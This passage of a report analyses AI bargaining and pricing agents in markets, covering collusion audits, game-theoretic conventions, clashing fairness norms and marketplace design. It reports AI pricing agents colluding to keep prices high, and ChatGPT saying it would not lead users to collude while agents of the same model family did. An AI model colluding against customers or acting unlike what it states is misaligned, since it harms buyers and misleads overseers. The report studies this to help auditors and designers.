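In the first row, both sides gain, and nobody else loses. In the second row, the sellers' agreement costs customers more than the sellers gain, because some customers stop buying.

An agreement between a buyer and a seller can also belong in the second row if all the sellers follow the same convention. The auditor can test this by letting the buyer's agent approach several sellers and instructing one of them to undercut the others. If the price falls and the other sellers follow, they had room to charge less. If it barely moves, it was probably close to cost already. In Garra's results, adding an active seller that behaved at random lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages, which suggests that such a seller can have a large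 effect.

The agents' writing is a poor guide to whether they collude. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents used words such as "collusion" in 34% of their notes and Claude agents in 21%, although the markets with only Claude agents were far more collusive than those with only DeepSeek agents. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, but pricing agents running on the same family of models kept prices high in their experiment.

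The auditor also has to test agents as firms use them. Bichler and colleagues recommend varying whether agents see rivals' prices, how much history they receive, how often they act and which competitors they face. They also recommend examining individual transactions, because a stable high price, repeated price cycles and one seller undercutting another can all produce the same average price.

Finally, the auditor needs to count the customers who never buy. In Lee's market, 1.7% of potential customers buy nothing at the competitive price and 23.7% at the monopoly price. Most of these customers would have paid more than the product cost to make, so a deal was possible. A marketplace that counts only failed negotiations would not record them, because they leave without making an offer.

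## Predicting how conventions change as agents adapt

A disagreement rate measured today holds only while agents keep making the same claims and models keep their shares of the market. An agent that remembers a failed deal may lower its next claim, and a firm whose agent earns too little may switch to another model. Evolutionary game theory describes both changes with the same rule, under which a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than average and less common if it earns less.

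### Two places where a population can settle

In O'Connor's version of the demand game, each player claims 3, 5 or 7 out of 10. Suppose a third of the agents make each claim and they meet at random. Agents that claim 3 always get it. Agents that claim 5 succeed in two thirds of their meetings and average 3.33, while agents that claim 7 succeed in one third and average 2.33. Claiming 5 therefore spreads until everyone does it, and then no meeting fails.

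A greedier starting population reaches a different outcome. If 70% claim 7, 20% claim 3 and 10% claim 5, the agents that claim 5 earn only 1.5 on average and die out. The next table shows what happens among the remaining two groups, and its last column shows what a lone newcomer claiming 5 would earn.

| Share claiming 3 (the rest claim 7) | Average for a claim of 3 | Average for a claim of 7 | Average for a newcomer claiming 5 |
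|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3/7, or about 43% | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |

When fewer than 3/7 of agents claim 3, those agents earn more than the ones that claim 7, so the claim of 3 spreads. When more than 3/7 claim 3, the claim of 7 earns more and spreads. The share claiming 3 therefore returns to 3/7 after any small disturbance. At that share, two agents that both claim 7 meet in 4/7 × 4/7 of encounters, so about 33% of meetings fail. Agents earn 3 on average, although all would get 5 if they all claimed 5. No agent can earn more by changing only its own claim, since a lone agent that claims 5 averages only 2.1.

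O'Connor cites research by the economist Peyton Young and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who found that populations are more likely to evolve the equal claim than the unequal ones. One reason is that the claim of 5 does well when agents of the same type meet more often than chance would bring them together. As before, let a fraction r of meetings always be between agents of the same type. Agents that claim 5 always succeed in those meetings, and agents that claim 7 always fail. In the mix of 3s and 7s, a newcomer that claims 5 then averages:

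15/7 + 5r

This is more than 3 once r exceeds 6/35, or about 17%. The claim of 5 can then spread from a handful of agents.

Without such meetings, the claim of 5 spreads only if many agents adopt it together. If more than 17% of all agents switch from 7 to 5 at once, the new claim earns more than 3 and then takes over. A firm would lose by switching alone, but an update to a popular model could switch enough agents at once.

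### Visible labels and lasting inequality

Agents often know something about each other, such as who is buying and who is selling. *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) reviews a simulation by Axtell, Epstein and Young (2001) of the effects such labels can have. Agents met in pairs, and each claimed 30, 50 or 70% of a pie. Each agent remembered its recent opponents' claims (the last ten, for example) and usually made the claim that would have earned the most against them, but occasionally chose at random.

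The simulation then gave each agent an arbitrary label, such as red or blue, and let agents keep a separate memory for each colour. In some runs, one colour came to claim 70 from the other, which always settled for 30.

Each colour's behaviour makes the other's sensible. If a blue agent remembers that five of its last ten red opponents claimed 70, it claims 30, because that would have earned it 30 every time, while claiming 50 would have earned 25 on average. If a red agent remembers eight blue claims of 30 and two of 50, it claims 70, because that would have earned it 56 on average, while claiming 50 would have earned 50.

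No deals fail, just as none would if everyone split equally, but red agents gain more than blue agents. If the two groups are the same size and agents split equally within their own group, red agents average 60 and blue agents 40.

Weisbuch repeated the exercise with agents that learned from their own past earnings instead of their opponents' claims. The unequal arrangement was again stable, but it arose only when one group started out biased towards high claims. Some populations settled on everyone claiming 30, which prevents clashes but leaves 40% of the pie unclaimed.

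AI agents get their starting bias from training. In the supply-chain study, for example, copies of some models favoured buyers far more than copies of other models did. If AI agents learn from experience as these simulated agents do, such a bias could outlast the conditions that produced it.

### When agents have different ideas of fairness

Both sides can want a fair outcome and still clash. Stastny and colleagues explain this with welfare functions, rules for scoring an outcome by what each side gets. In the following example, two agents must choose the same option, B or S, or both get nothing. They can also agree to toss a coin that both can see.

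| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian welfare function adds the payoffs and favours B, the egalitarian one uses the worse-off side's payoff and favours S, and the Nash one multiplies the payoffs and favours the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have independently trained agents to follow inconsistent welfare functions.

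Welfare functions rule out some outcomes. If one option gives the two sides 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher. In a symmetric game, where the sides could swap places without changing anything, a fair coin toss is optimal under every impartial welfare function. Normative disagreement therefore arises in asymmetric bargaining, where one side stands to gain more than the other.

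#### What happened when separately trained agents met

The experiments used small learning programs, not language models. Some learned with LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how the other will learn. Others used a version of tit-for-tat, learning one way of playing that maximised a chosen welfare function and another that punished a partner for breaking the rules.

Separately trained agents, as mentioned earlier, did worse together when a game had several cooperative outcomes. In a repeated game like the one in the table, each pair of LOLA agents that had trained together settled on an efficient outcome, but different pairs settled on different ones, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate. Two firms could therefore use the same training method and still end up with incompatible conventions by chance.

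The tit-for-tat agents could also end up retaliating over a disagreement about fairness. In one game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. An agent aiming for a more equal result would sometimes take a coin reserved for itself instead. Its partner, which was maximising their combined total, treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them.

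#### Agents that can follow several norms

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which let an agent play by different norms in different circumstances. In their version of tit-for-tat, the agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that it still classifies as cheating after this check.

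In the repeated coordination game, these agents failed only when their lists had nothing in common. Results also improved when just one of the two was adaptive.

But the search takes time. If two agents share two norms and each picks again at random after a mismatch, they match half the time, so they fail once on average before they coordinate. With five shared norms, they fail four times on average. A single sealed bid allows no second try, so this remedy suits repeated dealings or negotiations in which agents can first discuss which norm to use.

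Flexible agents can also be exploited. An agent that accepts either the utilitarian or the egalitarian outcome will always end up with the egalitarian one if its partner accepts nothing else. Owners may therefore prefer stubborn agents.

In the demand game, suppose one convention gives 55 to the seller and the other gives 55 to the buyer. A stubborn agent insists on the convention that favours its side, so it earns 55 against a flexible partner and nothing against another stubborn one. A flexible agent gives in to a stubborn partner and earns 45, and it earns 50 on average with another flexible agent. The two types do equally well when 90% of agents are flexible, and then 1% of meetings fail. If each convention instead gives 70 to the side it favours, the two types do equally well when 60% of agents are flexible, and 16% of meetings fail. Training agents to be flexible therefore works better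 when the conventions are close together.

Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs. In a real negotiation, an agent may be unable to tell whether its partner is bluffing or has a different idea of fairness.

### How language models settle on a convention

Language models can develop conventions through repeated meetings, but a group may end up with several. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network where each had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. The study included 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each, across eight network layouts.

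Four layouts mixed the agents well. The other four were more centralised or had tight clusters, so agents at opposite ends were further apart. The table shows how often agents matched in the last 50 rounds and how long it took for the number of letters in use to settle.

| Network | Matches, memory of 2 | Matches, memory of 10 | Rounds to settle, memory of 2 | Rounds to settle, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
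| Well mixed | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised or clustered | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

In both kinds of network, longer memories left more letters in use at the end. When agents had long memories, the clustered networks settled quickly because agents in the same neighbourhood soon agreed, but different neighbourhoods often chose different letters. Agents that linked neighbourhoods matched least often.

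The same kind of split could go unnoticed in a market. Suppose half the firms give 55 to the seller and the other half give 55 to the buyer. As calculated earlier, agents with opposite conventions clash in half of their meetings. If only 5% of meetings are between the two halves, the disagreement rate is 2.5%, and the market seems to have one convention. If a new marketplace then mixes the firms at random, the rate rises to 25%.

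The agents mostly chose the letter that recent partners had chosen, and their own past earnings explained their choices less well. This resembles the rule that Axtell, Epstein and Young gave their simulated agents, which makes those simulations more relevant to language models. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Gemini's choice 95% of the time and GPT-4o-mini matched it 94% of the time. Agents on different models may therefore adapt in similar ways, although they did not test groups that mixed models. The agents also had no stake in which letter won, whereas a seller cares whether the convention is 45 or 55.

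#### How one model changes its partner's play

When two different models play together, one can lead the other to adopt its strategy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When asked to answer without reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with one another. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected, and every larger model paired with it soon defected too.

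Defectors could affect a larger share of meetings than their share of the population. If 10% of agents ran on the defecting model and met others at random in pairs, 19% of meetings would include at least one defector.

The larger models' cooperation also depended on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", the three models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time. Tests with familiar labels may therefore poorly predict how agents will adapt in a real market.

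The spread of defection doesn't carry over directly to incompatible demands, because the best reply to a defector in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, while the best reply to a high claim in the demand game is a low one. If an agent adapts to a partner that always claims 70, it will claim 30. The clashes will stop, and the partner will keep most of the surplus.

Another of the study's games is closer to bargaining, because two players had to choose the same event but each preferred a different one. In 11 of the 12 mixed pairings, the players mostly or always chose the first player's favourite, whichever model played first. Such a rule would work well across models because it depends on the player's role. But the first player's favourite was also the first option listed, so the experiment can't show whether the players were following role or list order. When some models reasoned before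 answering, the second player sometimes chose its own favourite, and copies of the same model coordinated less reliably.

### Which models would users keep?

Users change the mix of models when they switch to one that earns them more. Researchers study this by treating the choice of model as a move in a larger game, called a meta-game. They measure what each model earns against every other and look for a mix that would persist, in which every model in use earns the same and no other model would earn more.

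In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied this method to nine language model variants and to negotiators that followed fixed rules or had learned by trial and error. The agents divided items that each side valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid negotiator called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models.

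A rigid agent like this would spread among users as long as it met enough agents that gave in. As it became common, it would more often meet copies of itself, just as agents that claim 7 do. A mix of rigid agents and agents that give in could then persist, with a steady rate of failed deals. Models that are hard to exploit would limit the share of rigid agents.

When agents can keep making offers, users may instead all choose the same model. The table shows the meta-game method applied to the three leading models in the supply-chain study. Each number is the share of the surplus that the row's model won against the column's model, averaged over buying and selling.

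| Own model | Against GPT-5.2 | Against Gemini-3-Pro | Against Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55.5% | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | 46.5% | 41% | 50% |

Gemini-3-Pro does best in every column, so users who cared only about their share would all end up using it. Each would then get 50% again, averaged over both roles. The disagreement rate would stay at zero, because all these pairs had always reached a deal, but the market would become a monoculture, more exposed to a fault in one model.

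Differences in price could slow or stop this process. In the shared-resource game, by contrast, GPT-5 Mini and Sonnet 4.5 might coexist, because each clashed less with the other than with copies of itself.

#### How the rules of the market change the outcome

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users switching models under different rules. Six language-model agents played four games in which each player can gain by exploiting the other. The simulation began with equal shares and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of models that earned more than average. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

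| Rule | Equal shares of six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator to whom players can delegate their choice | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added rule, users' switching drove out the more cooperative models, but under each of the other three rules it drove out the models that cooperated badly. In one game with contracts, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all models had equal shares of the population and the second-lowest after users had switched. A ranking of models therefore holds only for the population in which it was measured.

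These games differ from the demand game, and each combination of models had only three trials. Still, the results suggest that a marketplace can influence which models survive by letting partners meet again or making agreements binding, without choosing the models itself.

### Comparing the levers open to a designer

The designer of a marketplace, or a group of firms that trade with one another, has three main ways to change the disagreement rate.

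| Lever | Clashes | Simultaneous failure | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model mix | Fall only if the new pairings clash less | Diversity helps, but less if different models share errors | No reliable effect from using several companies' models |
| Publish a common convention | Disappear among agents that follow it | A badly timed revision can reach everyone | Easier if the convention fixes prices |
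| Train agents to follow several conventions | Fall if the agents' lists overlap and there is time to switch | Agents have something to fall back on | Agents may follow a rival's high price |

**Changing the mix** has the least predictable effect on clashes. It helped in the shared-resource game but would hurt where models have opposite conventions. A small change may not last. If only a few agents in the mix of 3s and 7s switched to demanding 5, they would earn less than the others and switch back. Using different models also gives limited protection against simultaneous failure, because they share many errors.

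Many clashes happen because agents follow different conventions, and publishing one convention addresses that cause. In the market split evenly between a convention that gives the seller 55 and one that gives the buyer 55, the disagreement rate is 25%. It falls to 16% if one convention grows to an 80% share and to 9% if it grows to 90%. An agent that buys as often as it sells earns more by following the more common convention, so adoption reinforces itself once a convention passes a 50% share.

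Firms that only sell or only buy need more persuasion to follow a convention. If the published convention gives 55 to the seller, a seller gains by claiming 55 instead of 45 only if more than 82% of buyers will settle for 45, so the designer has to convince sellers that buyers will comply. The designer also needs to choose the convention carefully at the start, because the simulations of labelled groups show that an unequal convention can last.

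A common convention creates a new way for many negotiations to fail at once. Suppose a marketplace replaces an equal split of 100 with 55 for the seller and 45 for the buyer, and the sellers' agents adopt the change a day before the buyers' agents. Sellers claim 55 and buyers claim 50, which is more than the total, so every negotiation fails that day. If the buyers' agents changed first, 5 would go unclaimed in each deal, but the negotiations wouldn't fail. To limit collusion, the convention can set how a buyer and a seller divide their surplus without setting a price for all sellers, and buyers' agents can remain free to approach several sellers.

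**Training agents to follow several conventions** doesn't require the market to agree on one. It also makes a sudden change less damaging, because an agent that meets an unfamiliar claim can try another rule it knows. But if all the agents get this ability from the same training, a fault in how they recognise conventions would affect them all at once. The designer also has to deal with stubborn agents, for example by limiting how often an agent may refuse every norm on a shared list. An agent that readily adopts its partner's convention may also match a competitor's high price, so its owner needs to restrict this flexibility to dealings between buyers and sellers.
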